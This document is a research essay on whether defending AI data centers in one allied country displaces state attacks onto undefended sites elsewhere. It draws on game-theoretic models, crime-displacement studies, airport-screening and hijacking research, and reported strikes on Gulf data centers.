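# Target displacement from defended to undefended AI data centers

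## What does it mean for an attack to be displaced from one data center to another?

Target displacement happens when defenses at one target lead an adversary to attack another instead. Terrorism researchers call it substitution, and criminologists have long studied the same pattern in burglary and street crime. The concept now applies to AI data centers because states have begun to attack them.

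Suppose countries A and B share a stronger ally, and each has a large AI data center. The ally sends air defenses to A but not to B. An adversary that had planned to strike the data center in A reconsiders and strikes the one in B instead. Defending A's data center has displaced the attack to B's. Displacement is not certain, since the adversary might also give up, attack A by some other means, or hit a port.

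The stronger ally in this case is the patron. A and B are compute hosts, meaning countries, or the data centers in them, that house the chips companies use to train and run AI models. Hardening means any measure that increases the resources needed to attack a site or reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, such as air defense, burial, guards or cyber defense. Sabotage here means any deliberate attack on compute, from covert tampering and hacking to drone and missile strikes.

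### AI data centers as targets

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. From the outside, these buildings look like warehouses. Inside, a rack of AI processors can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute.

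AI data centers concentrate a lot of power in a small space. The largest on Epoch AI's list, in the United States, has 1,246 megawatts (MW) of capacity for its computers alone. The five largest, all American, hold about 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts (GW) across the list's 99 sites. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A site costs roughly $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Nobody can hide or move a site that large and expensive, and Epoch AI, a private institute, finds and measures these sites from satellite images and building permits.

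Companies use AI data centers to train models and to run them. To train a model, tens of thousands of chips, sometimes more than 100,000, work on one computation for weeks or months. Chips that work together this closely are easiest to run in one place, which is a large part of why single sites keep growing. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Vogt and Kollars estimate that it needs about half the power of a training facility, and companies can spread it over many places more easily. Many sites do both training and inference.

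Whether an attack can be displaced depends partly on the adversary's goal. An adversary that wants to stop a large training run has few sites to choose from, and a smaller site in the next country that runs models for customers is a poor substitute. It has more sites to choose from if it wants to interrupt the services of a region's banks and ministries.

### Where allied compute sits

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves about 18 percent for all other countries. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures. Allied compute is therefore a minority of the total, and much of it is only planned.

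Gigawatt-scale projects announced in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil add up to almost 24 GW, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. That is more than the 20.4 GW that all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list can draw, including cooling. Companies went abroad largely for power and land. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, who heads the American power company Constellation, said the earlier thinking was that the United States would build with its allies in the Middle East if it could not build fast enough at home.

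The largest of these projects is a 5 GW campus in the UAE, which the U.S. Department of Commerce called the largest such deployment outside the United States in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (May 2025). At full size it could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Construction is still far from that scale. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the first phase as a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster whose first 200 MW were due to start up in 2026, and says the UAE is rethinking the later phases. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centers in the United States. In neighboring Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain plans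 more than 6 GW and says that work is on schedule despite the war, according to the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

The Nordic countries offer cool air and, in Norway, plentiful hydropower. Google is building an 840 MW campus in Norway. Further north, a contractor has begun work on 100 MW for the cloud company Nscale, with OpenAI as a customer and completion due in 2027 (Fenstad, *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, 2026). In Finland, a developer plans a campus that would grow well beyond 550 MW (Power Technology, *Pure DC plans $1.72bn AI data centre campus in Finland*, 2026). All the Nordic states belong to NATO, so an open strike there would risk war with the whole alliance. Vogt and Kollars expect Russia to rely more on gray-zone attacks, hostile acts that stop short of open war.

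Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, grew as a data center hub because Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Its planned capacity is 7,000 MW, about eight times the roughly 900 MW it now has across data centers of all kinds, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). An earlier edition of Epoch AI's list put one Johor site at 473 MW. Johor is "allied" only in a loose sense, since Malaysia has no defense treaty with the United States, and Tencent and Alibaba have invested there alongside Amazon and Microsoft. Vogt and Kollars find it hard to imagine a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia and think Beijing would more likely use diplomatic or other pressure to deny American firms access to their data centers there.

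### Why a state would attack one

One motive for attacking a data center is to slow a rival's AI development. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two competing states, each trying to expand its own supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers while degrading the other's. The model is qualitative and maps the actions a state could take, but it doesn't estimate how often states would take them.

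Attackers can also have motives that have little to do with who builds the best model. A data center serves many organizations at once, so an attack on it can hurt an economy broadly. When Iran struck Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026, banks and payment platforms lost digital services. If an army runs its planning or logistics on commercial computing, an enemy has a military reason to attack the data centers it uses. Experts told Axios that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace what it might lose in wartime. An adversary can also attack a country's data centers to put pressure on its more powerful ally. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations interpreted Iran's choice of targets this way, as a demonstration that it had many ways to make a direct conflict more damaging.

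An attacker's motive largely determines which targets can replace one another. A state that wants to embarrass a patron and frighten investors can attack a data center in almost any country allied with the patron, so defending the sites in one host country may well lead it to attack sites in another. But a state that wants to cripple a particular army's computing has no reason to bomb a data center that army doesn't use.

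In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. States would threaten to sabotage a rival's project, first covertly and as a last resort with missiles, and these threats would deter all of them from building it. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The main objection is the risk of escalation, since bombing data centers on a nuclear power's soil invites fierce retaliation. Critics also pointed out that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that norms should shift as security experts grasp the stakes, and that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. In *Crucial Considerations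 in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reviewed both sides and estimated the claim's probability, using China and the United States as the example. Delaney gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack hard enough to delay American AI by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down, for a combined probability of about 25 percent.

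Fear of escalation deters attackers less when the data center is in a third country. Vogt and Kollars note that borders give sites inside the United States and China some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. Sites in an allied country without a firm defense guarantee lack that protection. They are also less useful targets for sabotaging frontier AI, because all countries outside the two powers together hold less than a fifth of the compute. For now, economic harm and pressure on the host's patron seem to be stronger reasons to attack an allied site. Sabotaging frontier AI would become a stronger reason if companies began to train their best models abroad.

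### The forms displacement can take

The case of A and B is displacement by place, because the adversary attacks the same kind of target in another country. An adversary can also change the type of target and hit a refinery or an airport in A, which the patron's air defenses do not cover. Both are target displacement, because the adversary attacks something it would otherwise have left alone. How many attacks are displaced to B depends partly on the adversary's outside option, which is whatever it would do with its effort if it attacked no data center. If the adversary already found refineries nearly as attractive as data centers, better defenses in A may not displace any attacks to B.

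Method displacement is a change in the kind of attack while the target stays the same. Air defenses do not stop hackers, so an adversary that cannot get a drone through to data center A might try to break into its networks. An adversary can also shift from quiet methods to violent ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Delaney lists a policy that follows from the same worry. Those who want rivals to be able to check each other's AI projects might stop short of the highest level of cyber defense, so that a worried rival could hack instead of bomb. Both points are based on reasoning about incentives, not recorded cases.

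Displacement in time means that the adversary waits to attack the original site until its defenders move their equipment elsewhere, run short of interceptors or relax. Anyone who measures the defense only during its first months will wrongly conclude that it prevented the attack.

Defending one target can also reduce attacks on undefended targets nearby, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Part of the effect can be physical, because point defense covers a single site but area defense covers every site within a wide radius, which may cross a border. Attackers' beliefs also matter. An attacker who does not know where the defended zone ends may avoid the whole region, or may decide after several failures that data centers are not worth attacking.

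### Why a count of attacks cannot settle it

Suppose that the adversary attacked A five times and B twice last year. The patron then defends A, and this year A suffers one attack and B suffers five. The displacement onto B is 5 − N, where N is the number of attacks B would have suffered this year if the patron had left A undefended. We can't determine N from the recorded attacks alone, so we can't tell how many attacks the defense displaced onto B.

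| Attacks on B without A's defenses (N) | Attacks on B in fact | Effect of A's defenses on B | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 more | The adversary moved three attacks to B |
| 5 | 5 | none | The war widened, and B would have suffered anyway |
| 8 | 5 | 3 fewer | The war widened, and A's defenses spared B some of it |

The first row also shows what a patron can gain or lose. If A would again have suffered five attacks without its defenses, they prevented four, but three of those four landed on B. The alliance as a whole therefore suffered one fewer attack. In the third row, the same purchase of air defenses protected both countries.

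N can differ from last year's figure for several reasons. Wars intensify and die down. The number of targets grows, and a host that multiplies its data centers eightfold will probably attract more attacks whatever its neighbors do. Patrons tend to defend the hosts they expect an enemy to attack, so defended and undefended countries differ before any interceptors arrive. The count can also be wrong, because hackers and saboteurs hide their work while missile strikes make the news. If A's defenses led an adversary to switch from missiles to hacking, the recorded fall in attacks would partly reflect that change of method.

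If the count is complete, zero attacks at B means that no attack moved there. It doesn't show whether the adversary gave up, waited, or turned to another kind of target, such as a refinery.

Researchers can estimate N, with varying success. They can track a third data center that resembles B but that the adversary cannot reach, and check whether attacks on B rose when A's defenses went up or were already rising. They can also check whether the adversary had enough weapons for both sites, because if it did, a strike on B need not have replaced one on A. The most direct evidence would be the adversary's own planning records showing that it picked A, learned of the defenses and switched to B.

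## When should defending one site move an attack to another?

Economists who study terrorism predict displacement by modeling how an attacker chooses among targets. In the simplest version, the attacker can make only one attack. For each target, it multiplies the chance of success by the value it places on success, then subtracts the cost of the attack. It attacks the target with the highest result. Defending a target lowers the chance of success or raises the cost, so it can change which target ranks first.

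Todd Sandler and Harvey Lapan applied this reasoning in 1988 to two countries that face the same terrorist group. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes the steps. Each government first decides independently how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attack on its soil is to fail. The group then attacks the country where it expects the higher payoff, or neither if both payoffs are too low. The same steps can describe a state choosing which data center to attack when the possible targets are in several countries.

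### One attack and three data centers

Suppose that hosts A, B and C have data centers worth 100, 60 and 30 to the adversary. An attack on any of them succeeds with probability 0.8, and the cost of attacking is negligible. The adversary's expected gains are 80 from A, 48 from B and 24 from C, so it attacks A.

The patron then places one unit of air defense at A. Each unit halves the chance that an attack succeeds at the site it protects, so the expected gain from attacking A falls to 40. The expected gain from attacking B is still 48, so the attack moves there. If the damage to the alliance equals the adversary's gain, the alliance's expected damage falls from 80 to 48, while host B's expected loss rises from zero to 48.

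A weaker defense would not have moved the attack. If it had cut the chance of success at A only to 0.5, the adversary's expected gain there would still have been 50, more than the 48 at B. The attack moves to B once the chance at A drops below 0.48, and more defense at A then achieves nothing. A second unit there would cut the gain at A from 40 to 20, but the adversary already prefers B.

How much damage the first unit of defense prevents depends on the gap in value between the best target and the next one. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (Bier and Gutfraind, 2019) illustrates this with estimates of property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas, treating each area as a single target and each defense as perfect. An attack on New York would cause $413 million of damage. If the defender protects New York, the attacker turns to Chicago and causes $115 million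 of damage, 72 percent less. The paper also gives a made-up list of ten nearly equal targets, the first two worth 719 and 712. Protecting the first of those reduces the damage by only about 1 percent, because the attacker switches to the second.

Some data centers in the same region may be close substitutes for an attacker. After Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, suggested that a strike on any commercial site involving a foreign company could have had much the same effect. American sites offered Iran an extra benefit because big American technology companies drive the US stock market.

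A patron rarely knows the adversary's values precisely enough to calculate a threshold like 0.48. Sandler and Arce allow for this by making an attack on one target steadily less likely, and an attack on the other more likely, as protection at the first improves. A patron that defends A should therefore expect the risk to B to rise gradually, even if the adversary would switch targets at an exact threshold.

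### When hosts defend themselves

Hosts that buy their own defenses have a reason to outspend one another. After A buys a unit, B can buy one too, which cuts the adversary's gain from attacking B to 24 and sends the attack back to A, where the gain is 40. A can then buy a second unit, which lowers the gain there to 20 and leaves B and C tied at 24. The hosts have now paid for three units, and the adversary still attacks B or C.

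Lee (2013), in *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets*, found that identical targets protect themselves more heavily than they would if they coordinated. Lee proposes a binding contract under which all the targets share the victim's losses, so that each gains less by pushing an attack onto another. The contract works less well if nobody can verify which target a failed attack was aimed at, and Lee expects that problem to be worse between sovereign states than between private parties.

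In Sandler and Lapan's model, a country can spend too much or too little on defense, depending on whose people and property are at risk in each place. It overspends if an attack abroad would not hurt it, because it counts a displaced attack as a pure gain. It can underspend if its defenses also protect foreigners, because it does not count their safety. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global terrorism*, extended the model and found the same split between threats limited to home interests and globalized threats.

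Both errors can occur at once when data centers are in allied countries. If an American company owns the site in A, A's air defenses protect American property, which A may value less than the owner does. If the attack moves to B and hits another American site, A doesn't count that loss. The United States, as the patron whose companies own both sites, has a reason to count both losses.

Sandler and Arce point out that sharing intelligence can make the race worse if two governments still set their defenses separately, because each can use what it learns about the attackers' aims to push attacks onto the other.

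### When the attack leaves data centers altogether

So far the adversary has had to attack one of the three data centers. Now suppose it has an outside option worth 30, such as striking a refinery or keeping its missiles for later. It attacks a data center only if the best one is worth more than 30. Bier and Gutfraind treat the value of the outside option as the opportunity cost of an attack, since effort used on one system is not available for another.

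| Units of defense | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C | Target if it must attack a data center | Target with an outside option worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 48 | 24 | A | A |
| One at A | 40 | 48 | 24 | B | B |
| Two at A | 20 | 48 | 24 | B | B |
| One at A, one at B | 40 | 24 | 24 | A | A |
| Two at A, one at B | 20 | 24 | 24 | B or C | No data center |

The first unit at A still displaces the attack to B, because B's gain of 48 is more than the 30 from the outside option. The attacker chooses the outside option only when all three gains are below 30, which takes two units at A and one at B. C needs no defense because its gain is only 24. If the outside option were worth 50, one unit at A would be enough, because the gains of 40 at A and 48 at B would both be lower.

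In general, defending A moves an attack to B if B then offers the adversary more than A, C or the outside option. Driving the attack away from data centers altogether may not help the alliance if the adversary would attack one of the alliance's refineries instead.

A patron can also try to reward restraint, for example by easing sanctions while attacks stop. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) call such measures conciliatory in their review, *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*. They found only one empirical study of whether these measures work, on Israel, and they warn that visible concessions may encourage other groups to attack in the hope of winning concessions too.

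Some models omit the attacker's outside option, which can change the results. In *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025), the attacker must strike some surviving target in every round, even at a loss. In one example, three of the final positions are worth −7, −7 and −1.5 to the attacker, but all three rise to zero if it may decline to strike. Compulsory strikes make sense in combat, where the attacker has already committed its forces, but in peacetime a state can do nothing. During a war, its outside option is more likely to be another target.

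An attacker may also gain something from an attack that fails. Sandler and Arce call a terrorist group fanatical if even a failed mission benefits it, through publicity or martyrdom, and such a group is less likely to give up. A state may gain by making the defender use up scarce interceptors, which RUSI lists among Iran's aims in the Gulf. Suppose that using up the interceptors at A is worth 10 to the adversary whether or not the attack succeeds. Attacking A, the defended site, is then worth 50, more than the 48 for B, so the adversary still attacks A.

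### What displacement requires

An adversary must know about a defense to avoid it. Suppose the patron hides its unit at A. The adversary still expects a gain of 80 there and attacks, but its real chance of success is 0.4. The expected damage is 40, compared with 48 if the unit is visible, and B is not damaged. Lee notes that the incentive to outspend other targets disappears if the attacker has to choose without knowing how strong each target is.

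One hidden unit can protect both sites, an effect called diffusion of benefits. If the adversary knows that the patron has hidden a unit at either A or B, and thinks the two equally likely, it estimates a 0.6 chance of success at each. Its expected gains fall from 80 to 60 at A and from 48 to 36 at B. An outside option worth 65 would now be enough to stop the attack.

Car theft offers evidence on defenses that attackers cannot see. Lojack is a small radio device hidden in a car so that trackers can find it after a theft. In the United States, thieves could not tell which cars had it. Ayres and Levitt, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), found that auto theft fell sharply in central cities where Lojack was present and more modestly in the rest of the state.

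In Mexico, Ford installed the device only in certain models in four states and advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated that thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, or about 119 a year. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by about 22 a year, so 18 percent of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere. These estimates assume that theft in each state would otherwise have continued along its earlier trend. In the example with A, B and C, 60 percent of what A saves falls on B, so a model in which one attacker instantly picks the next-best target may greatly overstate displacement.

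A patron can hide some defenses more easily than others. Satellites can photograph a missile battery, but an adversary may not learn about better guards or network monitoring until an attack fails. But a defense that nobody knows about cannot discourage the first attack.

Displacement also requires that the adversary can reach the second target. If B and C are out of range, the adversary in the example can only attack A, at a gain of 40, or take its outside option. Defending A then protects it without harming anyone else. For a covert attack, reach depends on having agents or network access in the second country.

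*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, says that displaced crime is most likely to move somewhere close to the original site, because offenders know the area and its escape routes. Guerette cautions that this prediction is based more on theory than on measurement. A state with satellites and long-range missiles probably depends less on knowing the area than a burglar does.

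The second target must also serve the adversary's purpose. In Mexico, the additional thefts were of the same Ford models in unprotected states, and Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence of a shift to other models. This pattern is consistent with thieves stealing cars to sell particular parts. Similarly, an adversary that wants to disable one army's computing needs a second target that serves that army.

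Finally, the adversary needs weapons, people and time for the second attack. If it has already used its missiles on A, it cannot fire them at B. Guerette adds that even highly motivated offenders need time to scout a new area or learn a new method, so crime falls at least for a while.

Destroying an adversary's weapons does not displace attacks the way defense does. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model of two countries and one terrorist group, better defense in one country increases attacks on the other, but reducing the group's resources reduces attacks on both, so each country is tempted to leave offensive action to the other. Offensive action can also provoke more attacks, through recruitment or outside support, so its advantage over defense is smaller in practice than in the basic model.

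### Why a displaced attack can cost the alliance more

The adversary chose A when it could have attacked B, so unless something else has changed, an attack on B must be worth less to it than an attack on an undefended A. In the example, its expected gain drops from 80 to 48. Displacement is certain to leave the alliance better off too only if the two sides rank the targets in the same way.

Suppose that the data center in A trains AI models and that its owner can move the work elsewhere, so the alliance would lose 50 from a successful attack on it. The data center in B runs the country's payment systems and hospital records, and the alliance would lose 120 from a successful attack there. The adversary still values A at 100 and B at 60. Without defenses, it attacks A, and the alliance's expected loss is 0.8 × 50 = 40. With one unit of defense at A, it attacks B, and the expected loss is 0.8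 × 120 = 96. Defending A therefore reduces the adversary's expected gain but more than doubles the alliance's expected loss.

When an attack is equally likely to succeed at both sites, displacement leaves the alliance worse off if losing the second site would harm it more than losing the first. Criminologists call displacement malign when it makes matters worse and benign when the new crime does less harm.

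Displacement can also help the defender, if it moves the attack to an asset the defender values less. Bier and Gutfraind imagine three assets worth 10, 5 and 1 to the defender and 1, 10 and 5 to the attacker. The defender can protect one of them perfectly. If it protects the first, which it values most, the attacker strikes the second, as it would have done anyway, and the defender loses 5. If it protects the second instead, the attacker moves to the third and the defender loses only 1.

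This requires the defender to know what the attacker wants. The same paper models a defender that protects the airport with the most departures, Chicago's, from an attacker that chooses airports by city population. The attacker goes to Los Angeles, as it would have anyway, so the defense neither prevents nor displaces the attack.

Iran's strikes on the Gulf data centers suggest how far the two rankings can differ. The outages hit banks and payment services, but according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), Iran's Fars news agency said the strike in Bahrain was meant to identify the part such centers played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argued that Iran meant the strikes to create hesitation about the UAE's plans for AI infrastructure.

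A site's value for either purpose is a poor guide to how much its loss would disrupt daily life. A patron that ranks sites by computing capacity could therefore misjudge both which one the adversary will attack next and how badly the host will suffer.

### Where the model fits a state badly

A state can usually make more than one attack. Suppose the adversary can make two, on different sites. Without defenses, it attacks A and B, and the expected damage is 80 + 48 = 128. With one unit at A, the gains from attacking A, B and C are 40, 48 and 24, so it still attacks A and B, but the expected damage falls to 88. With two units at A, the gains are 20, 48 and 24, so the adversary attacks B and C. The attack on A moves to C because B was already a target.

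Defending one site does not move an attack to another if the adversary can attack every site. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives an example in which a defender divides one unit of protection between two targets. An attacker with one attack chooses the less protected target, but an attacker with two attacks hits both, however the defender divides the unit. Iran was also able to attack several sites in the Gulf, striking two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaging a third in Bahrain, according to Soliman (2026) in *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*.

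A state can also use more drones or hackers against some targets than others. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's model, the attacker divides its resources between two countries, and each additional unit used against one country achieves less than the last. The attacker therefore divides its resources so that a little more would be worth the same against either country. When one country improves its defenses, some but not all of the effort moves to the other.

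Suppose that damage at A, B and C grows with the square root of the effort spent there, and that the adversary divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Without defenses, it spends 69 percent on A, 25 percent on B and 6 percent on C. One unit of defense at A changes the shares to 36, 51 and 13 percent. About a quarter of the damage that A avoids then reappears at B, compared with 60 percent in the single-attack example, and some also reappears at C.

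States also have more to lose than terrorists. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003) argue in *The Ecology of Terror Defense* that the threat of massive retaliation protected the United States and its allies during the Cold War but works poorly against terrorists, who are hard to find and own little worth destroying. A state deciding whether to attack has to weigh the retaliation it expects along with the attack's other drawbacks.

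A promise of retaliation can therefore displace attacks just as air defense can. Suppose A has a defense treaty with the patron, and the adversary expects to lose 40 from retaliation if it attacks A. Its net gain from A falls from 80 to 40, below the 48 it can get from B, which has no treaty, so the attack moves to B even though the patron has deployed no interceptors. If the patron instead makes a credible promise to all three hosts, and the adversary expects to lose 55 from retaliation wherever it attacks, its net gain is 25 from A and negative from B and C. With an outside option worth 30, it attacks no data center.

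The retaliation an adversary expects depends on both the size of the threatened response and how likely it thinks the patron is to carry it out. Retaliation is less likely when nobody can trace the attack, which gives a state a reason to switch from missiles to hacking while keeping the same target. War also weakens the threat. The United States and Israel were already fighting Iran when it struck the Amazon sites, so Iran could expect less additional retaliation for hitting a data center than it would have in peacetime.

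## What happened to terrorist attacks when targets were hardened?

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. Hijackings had averaged more than 16 a quarter worldwide, but the number fell at once and stayed low. *The Terrorist Threat to Transportation Targets and Preventive Measures* (Jenkins, 2023) reports that terrorists had almost entirely stopped hijacking planes by 2020, although sabotage of aircraft remained a concern. Researchers agree that screening reduced hijackings overall but disagree about what the would-be hijackers did instead.

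The economist William Landes made the first estimate of the effect, using only American hijackings, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (1977). He put the extra cost of screening from 1973 to 1976 at $194 million, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking it deterred. Those figures imply that screening deterred between 21 and 60 hijackings. But other risks to hijackers rose at about the same time. Landes found that police caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and that hijackers' sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. The calculation also counts each deterred hijacking as an attack prevented. If some of those hijackers kidnapped someone instead, screening prevented fewer attacks, and each cost more to prevent than Landes estimated.

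### Fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking

Two other economists, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, looked for attacks that might have replaced the hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), they counted each type of attack in every quarter from 1968 to 1988 and estimated how six policies had changed the counts. They included only transnational attacks, those involving the people, property or institutions of more than one country.

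Their method, a vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type. Last quarter's hijackings, for example, help predict this quarter's kidnappings. For each policy, the researchers add a variable that is 0 before the policy starts and 1 afterward. Its coefficient measures the change in attacks that the earlier counts do not predict.

In a made-up example with one type of attack, the number of hijackings each quarter is 8, plus half of the previous quarter's number, minus 7 if airports have metal detectors. Without detectors, the number settles at 16, because 8 plus half of 16 is 16. With detectors, it drops to 9 in the first quarter and eventually settles at 2. The immediate effect is 7 fewer hijackings a quarter, and the long-run effect is 14 fewer. When the model includes several types of attack, a fall in hijackings can also change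 the predicted number of kidnappings or assassinations.

Enders and Sandler estimated that metal detectors led to 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but also to almost 12 more hostage-takings away from aircraft, such as kidnappings and sieges of buildings, and 7 more assassinations. The total change in attacks also includes a fall in threats and attacks on diplomats. Still, the replacements may have done more harm than the hijackings, because an assassination always kills someone and a hijacking may not.

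The United States fortified its embassies and missions in October 1976, and attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three. Enders and Sandler found that, in the long run, there were fewer barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside, but more assassinations. *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001) reports that the earlier attacks on embassies had usually injured nobody, while the assassins killed staff who had left the secure grounds. The NSF, the American science funding agency, reported Sandler's conclusion that attacking people instead of buildings may have led to fewer incidents but more human harm.

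Enders compared terrorist groups to business firms in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. Both try to economize on scarce resources, so when one type of attack starts to take more resources, a group should switch to a similar type. When metal detectors make hijackings harder, for example, the group moves some of its money and people to kidnappings.

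The 1993 estimates assume that nothing else changed the number of kidnappings and assassinations in early 1973, which is hard to check. If groups that had never hijacked a plane took up kidnapping around then for unrelated reasons, the estimates would include those kidnappings in the effect of metal detectors.

### How much the systematic review adds

Many later writers rely on a systematic review for the claim that metal detectors displaced attacks. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven with at least moderately rigorous evaluations of a policy. Five of the seven covered airport security. Their estimates averaged 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other types per period, usually a quarter. All the estimates combined averaged a fall of 0.96, with a 95 percent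 confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These numbers are averages of separate estimates, not changes in the total number of attacks, so they can't be read as a one-for-one trade. If hostage-takings and assassinations each rose by 6.8, for example, the average rise would be 6.8 but the total rise would be 13.6. Some categories also overlap, since an assassination can also be counted among attacks that caused deaths. Lum and colleagues warn that their averages are only illustrative, because the studies cover different periods and measure different things.

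The five studies are also not independent of one another. Enders and Sandler wrote three of them, one with Jon Cauley, who wrote a fourth with another co-author. All four draw mainly on the same chronologies of transnational terrorism. The fifth, by Landes, covers only hijackings, so all of the review's evidence that other attacks rose after airports installed metal detectors comes from a small group of collaborators using largely the same data.

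The review found an average fall of 0.45 attacks when embassies were fortified, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that fortification did not appear to reduce attacks on diplomats. But that average includes hijackings and threats, which a stronger embassy wall would hardly affect, so attacks on the embassies themselves may still have fallen.

The data are also old. None of the five airport studies covers any year after 1996. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to what works in crime prevention, rates airport screening as promising for reducing hijackings but cautions that the results may not apply to the security measures airports use today.

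### Who the hijackers were

The criminologists Dugan, LaFree and Piquero examined 1,101 attempted hijackings around the world from 1931 to 2003 in *Testing a rational choice model of airline hijackings* (2005), with especially complete data on 828 from before 1986. They estimated the risk of another attempt using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate a patient's risk of dying at each moment after treatment. They report that new attempts became less likely after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints.

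Metal detectors reduced criminal hijackings but not terrorist ones, according to the summary in *Reducing the anticipated benefits or likelihood of success of an attack* (2012) from START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland. Hijackings to Cuba, many of them by people who just wanted to get there, also fell after Cuba made hijacking a crime in 1970.

Terrorists probably committed only a small share of all hijackings. Susan Fahey and colleagues classified 122 of the 1,019 hijackings from 1948 to 2007, or 12 percent, as terrorism. The others were for transport or extortion. A rate of more than 16 hijackings a quarter would mean over 320 in the five years before screening began, more than twice the number of terrorist hijackings that Fahey and colleagues found in six decades.

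This makes Enders and Sandler's result harder to interpret. Someone who hijacked a plane to reach Cuba had no reason to kidnap an ambassador after airports installed metal detectors. If terrorist hijackings did not fall, the detectors displaced none of them, and the rise in hostage-taking must have had another cause. But terrorist hijackings were rare, so a statistical test could easily miss a real fall.

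One analysis tested for displacement more directly by using the Global Terrorism Database, a large public record of attacks, to track only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. It found displacement to some alternative types of attack, targets and weapons, but diffusion of benefits, meaning a decline in attacks, for others.

Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, used the same database to test whether three counterterrorism measures had changed terrorists' choice of weapons, targets or types of attack. Hsu compared the number of attacks after each measure with the number predicted from the earlier pattern. The measures worked, and in most cases Hsu found no displacement.

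Hardening could also lead attackers to use more force against the same target. Hsu and David McDowall tested this with 31 years of data on attacks against aviation and US diplomatic targets, and found that the attacks did not become deadlier after security improved (University at Albany, *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?*, 2017). The test covers only attacks on the hardened targets, so it cannot show whether terrorists attacked something else.

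### The Israeli barrier

Israel began building a barrier in the West Bank in mid-2002, during a wave of suicide bombings. It built the barrier in sections, so attackers blocked at one section could try a stretch that was still open. They could also attack Israelis on the Palestinian side. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016) used this to test for displacement, drawing on Israel Security Agency records of 17,706 attacks from 1999 to 2011, of which 3,296 took place on the Israeli side.

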